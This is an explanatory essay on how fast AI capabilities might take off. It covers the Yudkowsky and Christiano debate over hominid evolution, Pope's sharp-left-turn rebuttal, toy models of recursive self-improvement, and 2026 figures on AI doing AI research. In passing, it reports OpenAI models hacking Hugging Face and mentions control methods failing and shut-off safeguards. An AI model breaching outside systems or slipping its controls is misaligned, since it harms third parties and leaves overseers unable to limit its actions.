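In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that how quickly an AI could improve by working on its own design depends on the returns to cognition, or how much more ability a given amount of further work produces. If each gain took ten times as much work as the last, even a self-improving machine would soon improve very slowly. He uses hominids, the human line since its split from chimpanzees, as evidence that intelligence did not become harder to improve in this way.

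He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early upright hominid, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so the later step did not take ten times as long as the earlier one. He admits that anyone can pick three fossils with convenient gaps, and that the comparison needs some measure of how much cognition improved in each gap. His measure is an overall impression of brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats adapted for speech, which he thinks show steady or slightly accelerating improvement.

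He puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better thinking did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. He attributes most of the gain to better algorithms, meaning changes in how the brain processes information, rather than to size. His reason is that organs can grow quickly when selection favours it, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

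Yudkowsky also considers how much energy a brain uses. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If thinking better would not be worth the extra energy, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. He concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to install so much of it that their bills rise. But cooking and a richer diet may have made energy easier to get, in which case brains could have grown even if each extra neuron added less than the one before.

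Population genetics supplies a further argument. A mutation with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations. If the benefit had shrunk a hundredfold, to 0.03 per cent, only about one such mutation in 1,700 would have spread, and each would have needed 87,500 generations. At 20 years per generation that is 1.75 million years, nearly all the time since *Homo erectus*. So the mutations that improved hominid brains cannot have become that much less useful to their carriers. They could still have added less and less to intelligence, if small mental advantages brought large rewards. Yudkowsky accepts that this might have happened, for example if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer.

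Even if the argument is correct, it does not imply a sudden takeoff, because selection that is constant and has steady returns produces steady progress. Yudkowsky gets a sudden takeoff by adding that an AI could use each gain in intelligence to help make the next, which hominids could not do with their own brains. In 2021, he instead emphasised that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain had made a very wide range of new abilities possible at once.

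### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the jump reflects what selection was favouring at the time. He says a chimpanzee's success depends very little on any talent for technology, science or passing on knowledge. Even an early human who taught useful skills to the next generation might have had hardly any more children as a result, however much the group gained. Selection therefore did little to build these abilities until late, and simple changes that would have greatly improved them could have gone unmade for millions of years.

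AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change would make a weak system much more useful, someone will probably make it while the system is still weak.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a creature has two skills, reasoning and learning from others, each scored from 0 to 8, and its power is the product of the two scores. Each step raises one score by a point. Natural selection rewards only reasoning at first, and starts to reward learning from others once reasoning has reached 8. Developers care about power from the start and raise both skills together:

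| Steps completed | Power under natural selection | Power under developers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 32 | 36 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 |

Both processes finish at the same point, but natural selection would produce nothing visible for eight steps and then a rapid rise, while the developers would have a moderately powerful system halfway through.

Christiano turned this view into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

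Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had not aimed at general intelligence, but denied that this made the human case irrelevant. Natural selection can add only a modest number of genes in a few million years, he argued, so a few changes to an ape must have been enough to produce a mind that could master nuclear physics. He concluded that some designs gain a large range of abilities from a small addition, and that AI researchers might find one. He thought Christiano had explained why AI could be different, but had not shown that it would be. He also rejected the assumption that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology will have a comparable share of the impact. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 per cent of what is in a human brain but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world.

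*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that natural selection moves in small steps, so if ability rose steeply as it did so, some small changes must have produced large gains. This is weak evidence that AI developers will find such changes too. A reader of that essay defended Christiano by arguing that evolution before the hominids may be irrelevant, because selection was not favouring general intelligence then. That leaves a few million years in which progress was fast for evolution but may have been quite smooth.

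The defence seems right about the shape of the curve. Fossils do not record reasoning ability well enough to show a jump within the hominid period, and comparing humans with chimpanzees shows only the end points. But Yudkowsky's point about the number of changes still holds, because it depends on how few changes evolution made, not on when they began.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent. If the two were independent, there would be a 15 per cent chance that both are true, but he warned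 that neither question is precise. He thought Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

On the first question, he offered three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching:

- Such skills are not much use to an animal with weaker general and social abilities (40 per cent).
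- They would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them (45 per cent).
- They are too complex for such an animal to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the second supports Christiano's argument. In the example with two skills, if learning from others were useless until reasoning reached 8, the developers would have to raise reasoning to 8 first, as natural selection did, and would see the same sudden rise.

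Ngo found some support for the first explanation in work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of about 1 / (1 − p) learners before someone gets it wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95 per cent it is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase how much a group retains. But because some skills are harder than others, a species might copy nut-cracking reliably long before it can copy boat-building. Sharp gains in individual skills could therefore add up to a gradual rise in culture as a whole.

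The second explanation is also open to doubt, because a talker needs a listener and listeners need some protection from lies, so selection on individuals might not favour early language. But Ngo pointed out that animals have evolved many other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

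His doubts about the second question concern AI researchers, who can overlook good ideas for years, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple versions of them in 1969. Such an oversight could matter more as computing gets cheaper, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain at first might bring a very large one if researchers discover it after computing power has grown a thousandfold. Developers also have to train on proxies for usefulness, so they too may improve one thing for a long time while neglecting another.

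This last doubt weakens Christiano's contrast but does not remove it. A company soon learns if customers have no use for its product and can change its methods within months, whereas natural selection is not guided by any such feedback about which skills would matter to later generations.

### Sudden by which clock?

The human rise to dominance was sudden only compared with what came before it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has farmed for only about the last 10,000. Those 10,000 years cover about 500 generations, and few people in any of them would have noticed a takeoff.

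In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that 10,000 years of human progress might correspond to a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. Simple proportions give similar answers. Ten thousand years is 0.17 per cent of the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split, and 0.17 per cent of the 70 years since AI research began is about six weeks. If we use the 3.5 billion years since the first cells instead, the same 10,000 years corresponds to less than two hours. Evolutionary history gives us no reason to choose one period over the other, so we cannot use the analogy to estimate how long an AI takeoff would last.

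Christiano prefers to compare the rates of two processes at the moment one overtakes the other. He argued that culture must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast, rather than when culture was already far faster. Likewise, he expects AI to overtake human researchers when its contribution is doubling about once a year. Yudkowsky asked when hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Nobody can answer that, because genes and knowledge have no common unit, but Christiano's argument requires only that culture sped up without a sudden jump.

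Yudkowsky argues against that assumption that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. His usual example is a nuclear reactor, where each neutron released leads on average to k more. After 10,000 rounds of fission, fewer than one in 20,000 neutrons will be left if k is 0.999, but there will be about 22,000 times as many as at the start if k is 1.001. Whether intelligence has such a threshold depends on how its gains feed back on one another, and the human case is the only example anyone has proposed.

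### How much of the leap was culture?

A single human could not build a spacecraft, or even grow wheat, without knowledge other people accumulated. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls the capacity for cumulative culture arguably the most distinctive feature of human general intelligence. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes the compounding of human technology to cumulative culture, because language lets a group change its behaviour faster than natural selection could change its genes.

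The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 although Aboriginal people had lived there for thousands of years. The explorers ate nardoo, a local plant, but did not prepare it safely. They had large brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but lacked a method that the local people had learned from their ancestors. Robin Hanson has also long attributed the human advantage mainly to the ability to share and build on innovations.

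Psychological tests give some support. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The comparison is imperfect because two-year-olds still have much of their mental development ahead of them and have already spent two years in a human culture.

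If culture were the whole explanation, a chimpanzee raised in a human home should pick up most of human culture. Keith and Catherine Hayes tried this in the late 1940s with a chimpanzee named Viki, who learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees are badly equipped for speech, but apes that learned signs or symbols did not go on to discuss ideas either. The bonobo Kanzi, one of the most successful, understood unfamiliar spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child. Apes gain less from human culture than humans do because their brains are less able to use it.

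Brains and culture probably shaped each other. As useful knowledge accumulated, people who were better at learning it had more surviving children, and their descendants could maintain still more knowledge. *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) suggests that such a self-reinforcing process might explain why human intelligence is so far from that of other animals. Yudkowsky points out that this affects the hominid argument, because the more of the Moon landing we attribute to writing and large populations, the less we can attribute to better brains, and the less we can learn from it about the returns to improving a brain.

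### Does AI have a cultural leap ahead of it?

The cultural account can make an AI takeoff look either less or more sudden. Chimpanzees gained little by becoming better at cultural learning because they had no stock of knowledge to learn from, and they could not build up that stock without better cultural learning. Language models did not face this problem, because they had a vast amount of human writing available from the start. Every small improvement in their ability to learn from text was immediately useful, and each generation has absorbed more of that writing. On this view, AI systems have been gaining the benefits of human culture gradually, and no leap like the human one remains.

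But AI systems may gain much from sharing knowledge with one another. Yudkowsky argues that humans may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it" in their ability to share knowledge. People have to put what they know into words, and each learner needs years of study. An AI system could copy a complete skill directly, or run thousands of duplicates of its most capable version. Yudkowsky also gives the opposing case, that the first small amount of sharing brings most of the benefit and perfect sharing adds comparatively little.

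The two cases differ in how often different minds discover the same thing. Suppose 1,000 workers each make one discovery a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of learning each of the others' discoveries. If all the discoveries are different, each worker ends the year knowing about 11 of them, compared with one if nobody shares. With perfect sharing, each would know all 1,000, about 91 times as many. Now suppose there are only 20 discoveries to make and 50 workers make each one. With the same 1 per cent chance, each worker ends up knowing about 8.5 of the 20, so perfect sharing would give them only about 2.4 times as many.

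Copies of the same AI model may resemble the second group more than the first, because they have the same knowledge and tend to try the same approaches. But their discoveries will differ if they work on different problems. In-context learning is normally temporary, so what a system works out during a conversation or task can be lost afterward. Developers can reduce this loss by having systems keep written notes or by training later models on records of successful work. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* suggests that people and AI systems may already be producing material on the internet that AI could use to build a cumulative culture.

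These methods can improve gradually, which would favour Christiano's forecast. A sudden gain would require something that simpler methods could not approximate, such as a way to transfer skills directly between models without damaging what they have already learned.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI coined the term "sharp left turn" for a stage at which an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and biological engineering. He modeled this on humans, whose minds evolved through selection for survival as hunter-gatherers but could also do mathematics. Soares also predicted that methods for controlling AI would fail at that stage. This is a separate claim, since a system could gain abilities suddenly even if those methods kept working.

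Pope replied in 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which attributes the speed of the human rise to a peculiarity of evolution: nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even a small part of what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate.

To estimate the size of the effect, he supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, against one round of natural selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Estimates of how much information selection gains per generation range from less than a bit to thousands of bits, so the ratio could be wrong by a factor of thousands, but it would probably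 remain large.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing into training one large model, rather than running millions of separate learners and deleting each one after slightly adjusting its design. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it also uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest. With threefold increases, the figure is 50 per cent. Inheriting everything earlier models learned would therefore be a moderate gain, far smaller than the one humans made when they stopped losing almost all they had learned.

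He does not rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems might speed up AI research or deliberately collect new data that gives them new abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. He also expects AI systems' abilities to be only as broad as their training data, because he attributes human versatility to a gradual expansion of the information people could learn from, not to a small change in the brain.

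*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes this history, pointing out that a trait can distinguish modern humans without having caused their rise. Modern wolves and chihuahuas also differ greatly, but that does not show that the chihuahua's ancestors had a capacity for loyalty that something kept them from using. Chimpanzees also have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, that the young learn from their elders, so some knowledge already passed between generations before humans existed. Something else must explain why chimpanzee traditions did not build on one another, and it may be that chimpanzees lacked the kind of brain change Yudkowsky describes.

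Pope also assumes that individual hominids became more capable smoothly as their brains improved. That is plausible, but it is the point in dispute, and the fossils do not settle it. His explanation of the human jump weakens the case for a sudden AI takeoff but does not eliminate it, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

Another difficulty is that Pope compares only training runs, where little is lost. Companies now run very large numbers of copies of a trained model, and much of what those copies work out is lost when they finish. This loss resembles the barrier between animal generations more closely than training does. How much AI could gain from keeping this material depends on how much of it is new, which nobody has measured well.

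### AI progress so far

The simplest version of the hominid argument, in which tripling brain size produces a leap in intelligence, now has plenty of evidence against it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and developers have since increased training computation many times over. The systems improved greatly, sometimes in surprising ways, but no single tripling in scale produced a jump as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky's version is harder to test, because he attributes the difference between chimpanzees and humans mainly to algorithms.

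The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, measures general AI progress by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. The pace has stayed roughly the same since.

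That is an acceleration, but not a jump. Even if a single release had produced all 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it would have equaled a little over a year of progress at the existing rate. However, 15 points at one part of the index may not represent the same gain in ability as 15 points at another, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a sudden change in one of them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete measure. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for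 recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. A sudden rise beyond that level could go undetected. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, so doubling the horizon would not necessarily double what a system can do in an office or laboratory.

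The steady trend is what Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and so on until they were speeding up programming considerably, and coding assistants have developed in much that way. But Yudkowsky also expected useful early systems, and he placed the break later, when a system becomes general enough or good enough at improving AI. Most of what has happened so far is therefore compatible with both views:

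| Observation | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise steadily while people direct the research | Expected | Possible, with the jump still to come |
| AI tools become useful well before they match experts | Expected | Possible |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Expected | Unlikely |
| Ability leaps by many years of progress without a matching rise in spending or computing | Unlikely | Expected |
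| A system masters many unfamiliar fields without new training data | Unlikely | Expected |

The condition about spending matters because the two men interpret AlphaGo differently. Yudkowsky regards it as a clear break in the trend. Christiano suspects that Go programs improved so abruptly because DeepMind put a large team and a lot of money into a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He expects fewer such surprises in fields where companies already spend as much as they can. A leap by a project with ordinary resources would therefore be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than another heavily funded leap like AlphaGo's.

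The economic test has not produced a result. World output is growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 19 per cent needed to double it in four years. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that regulation and slow adoption would keep growth near its usual rate until the takeoff itself, so ordinary growth does not count against him. Ordinary growth would count against Christiano only if an AI capable of transforming the world arrived before the economy had sped up.

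## What changes when intelligence is built with technology?

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI. Evolution has no equivalent. Natural selection produced human brains, and humans used them to create farms, laws and aircraft, but never a better human brain. Teaching can add knowledge to a brain and surgery can repair one, but neither changes the design that children inherit, and a baby born today has much the same brain as one born 50,000 years ago.

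In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little, while tools, institutions and shared knowledge have increased human techne enormously.

In a biological version of the intelligence explosion, people would have to redesign their children's brains so that those children could redesign the next generation's more effectively. Gene editing might one day allow this, but each round would take about 20 years, and nobody knows which changes to make. The shift from natural selection to human designers happened only once, so it is not a precedent for a loop in which each product improves the next.

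### The loop that biology left open

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI would close this loop, in blog posts written during a debate with Robin Hanson and later collected in a book. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that hominids pulled away from other primates through a cascade, in which one improvement led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other minds may have helped them model their own. A summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted also defines a cycle as a process that happens more often each time it is completed, and an insight as information that makes many other problems easier.

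Recursion, in Yudkowsky's sense, is stronger than any of these. It occurs when the system doing the improving produces a better version of itself. A scientist who learns statistics will reason better about data, but she cannot inspect or rewrite the circuits she reasons with. A program can read its own code, make an exact copy, change the copy and test it while the original keeps running. If the program is good at designing AI, its successor may be better at it.

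Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously had to accept, and that each one made it easier to improve everything else. Yet the economy's growth rate has rarely jumped. He also asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that office workers with modern computers were only 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950, even at making better computer tools.

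Yudkowsky acknowledged that a closed loop is also not enough to produce an explosion. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. If a compiler that produces faster programs compiles itself, it will run faster. But it still translates code in the same way, so compiling itself again produces the same program, and the improvement stops after one round.

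Today's AI systems fit his description only in part. Anyone with access to a neural network can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. But its abilities are stored in billions of numerical weights that neither people nor AI systems can yet edit with much understanding. Developers usually improve a language model by changing the data, training code or architecture and then training a new version. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine quickly rewrite programs around a language model, but retraining the model itself can take months and many chips.

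### Intelligence outside the brain

Chollet, who denied that a person could design something smarter than a person, thinks Yudkowsky's picture puts too much intelligence inside one mind. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that human intelligence lies largely in that wider system. In his summary of the argument, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck."

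Chollet argues that civilisation has long improved itself recursively, using its tools to make better tools and its knowledge to find more knowledge. He says bottlenecks and diminishing returns have kept this from leading to explosive growth. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep increasing at the linear pace of other scientific achievements, even with AI's help.

Whether progress has been linear depends on the measure. World output, for example, has grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution. But Chollet is right that new ideas have become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

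In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says recursive self-improvement is only one reason to expect rapid gains. Go programs had just improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. He also thinks the civilisation of 2017 could fairly be called magical from the perspective of 1517, so progress that looks slow can still add up to an extraordinary difference.

A more direct answer follows from his 2008 argument. Civilisation has improved its books, instruments and institutions, but the brains using them have stayed the same. Its history therefore shows how a cycle of improvement works when one part can't be upgraded. Better minds could greatly speed up progress if brains were the main limit. If Chollet is right that the environment is the limit, they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, materials and other people. The main limit probably varies by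 subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also emphasise tools. They object to treating AI as a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still normal technologies in their sense. According to a summary of the paper, human power comes from the use of tools and not from raw intelligence. If so, AI can make people more powerful, as earlier tools did. Comparing a very capable AI with an unaided human would be misleading, because people will have AI systems of their own.

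The weak point is the assumption that people will remain the ones using the tools. A plough or a spreadsheet is useless until someone decides what to do with it. An AI system that can direct other software, run experiments and choose what to try next could use human techne without a person at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that capability is different from power, and that people can limit an AI system's power through monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also expect regulation and slow adoption to hold back AI's effects. Critics answer that even a gradual change can be unlike any earlier one.

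None of this rules out a loop inside AI research, which is unusually well suited to one. The work happens mostly on computers, many results are easy to measure, and the people who build the tools also use them. But such a loop would still need physical resources.

### Chips, energy, data and experiments

AI developers use chips to train and run models and to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. An AI system that produced ten times as many ideas would therefore soon need more chips to test them, unless it became better at predicting which ideas would fail.

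Computing may also limit how much a good idea is worth. Many improvements to training have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing available for training. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Brilliant algorithms would then be useless until someone built more data centres. The pattern could have another explanation, though. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they kept building large models, and they might find other kinds if they could no longer get more chips.

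New data centres need power, money and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Better AI can bring in more revenue, which can help pay for chips. This creates a second, economic loop, but factories and power stations take much longer to build than software.

Data could become another limit. AI systems can create their own practice problems when a computer can check the answers, but they struggle more to create reliable data about how a negotiation will turn out or how a patient will feel in five years.

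Progress also depends on how evenly AI speeds up the parts of a job. Suppose training has two stages that take equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage infinitely efficient would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which efficiency rises quickly until the unimproved stage takes nearly all the computing. Hard ceilings have a similar effect. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

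### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how these forces combine. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets developers reach the same capability with half the computing. Let R be research effort. The rate of improvement is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R,

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R × A^(−β). If R never changes and β is above zero, growth slows as the software improves. This is why human researchers have needed growing teams to sustain steady progress.

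Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that R is proportional to A. This could happen if software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and if nothing else limits their work. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−β), so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^(1−β). If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
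|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |

With β = 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41. The doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take 3.4 years. In practice, one of the model's assumptions would stop holding before then.

When β = 2, each doubling halves the growth rate, so software improves by the same amount every year. Chollet expects this kind of linear progress, and here it occurs even though AI does all the research. Automating AI research therefore does not necessarily produce an explosion.

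At β = 1, growth is exponential, but whether it counts as an explosion depends on the rate. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes this point with the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but slowly.

Bottlenecks weaken the link between software (A) and research effort (R). Suppose R is proportional to A^φ, where φ is below 1 because research also depends on a fixed supply of chips and people. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ−β), so it rises with A only if φ is larger than β. With φ = 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software only doubles research effort, and the case with β = 0.5 produces growth at a constant rate instead of an explosion.

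### Estimates of β and φ

We can estimate β from past progress. If A has grown at a steady rate, then R × A^(−β) has stayed constant, so R must have grown β times as fast as A. Cunningham and colleagues take both software efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, which gives β = 1, the boundary in the simplest version of the model. This estimate assumes that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of discovery. That assumption is too optimistic if researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work.

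The estimate is very uncertain because researchers disagree about how fast software has improved. Here are some of the published rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the β that each implies if research effort tripled every year:

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied β |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 1.2 |
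| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 0.5 |

The rates in the table cover almost the whole range from explosive to very slow progress. They measure different things, so the true range may be narrower, but the history of AI software does not yet show which case applies.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how strongly better AI increases research effort. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly a 15 per cent improvement in software efficiency. If β = 1, that point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain an acceleration without more people and chips.

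They compare this estimate of 15 per cent per point with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic researchers said that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

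In the model, 9 per cent per point implies a φ of about 0.56. With β = 1 and no growth in people or chips, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 36 per cent longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. The figure for β also comes from data that mostly predate coding agents. Two of the economists wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

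A similar model gives two more reasons why an acceleration might be slow to appear or might not last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research becomes harder. If the ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. But an improvement helps only once developers have built it into a working successor. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gains can grow by at most about 50 per cent every six months, however fast the research is.

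The ratio can also fall again. In Burtsev's main example, capability x starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1 without a new research approach. Difficulty rises as 2 / (1 − x). If the strength of the feedback stays at 4, the ratio starts at 2 and drops to 1 when x reaches 0.5. Improvements would amplify one another up to that point and die away after it. A major new idea could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

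Sharing could have the opposite effect. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. Measuring one laboratory at a time could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

### AI in AI research in 2026

The most detailed figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from companies describing their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March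 poll, 130 research staff estimated a fourfold increase in their output compared with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Claude is strongest where someone has already set a goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

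AI agents have done much worse on code that people had already optimised. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further 1 per cent took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR had six AI models continue from there, with up to $10,000 of computing, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the lower branches. Such robots can pick a lot in a fresh orchard but still leave most of the fruit for people with ladders. If AI research is like this, large early gains may be a poor guide to later ones.

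Choosing what to work on has been harder for AI. Anthropic looked at 129 cases where its researchers had gone off course and asked a separate Claude to judge whether the researcher or a model had suggested the better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. In a separate project on AI safety, Claude agents designed all the experiments and far outperformed two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

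By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic based the figure on its own internal messages and documents. It found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

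OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also said in early September that it had paused some training after its models hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Safety failures can therefore also slow the loop.

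People have become one of the main bottlenecks. Anthropic says engineers can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, if AI made two thirds of a company's research four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

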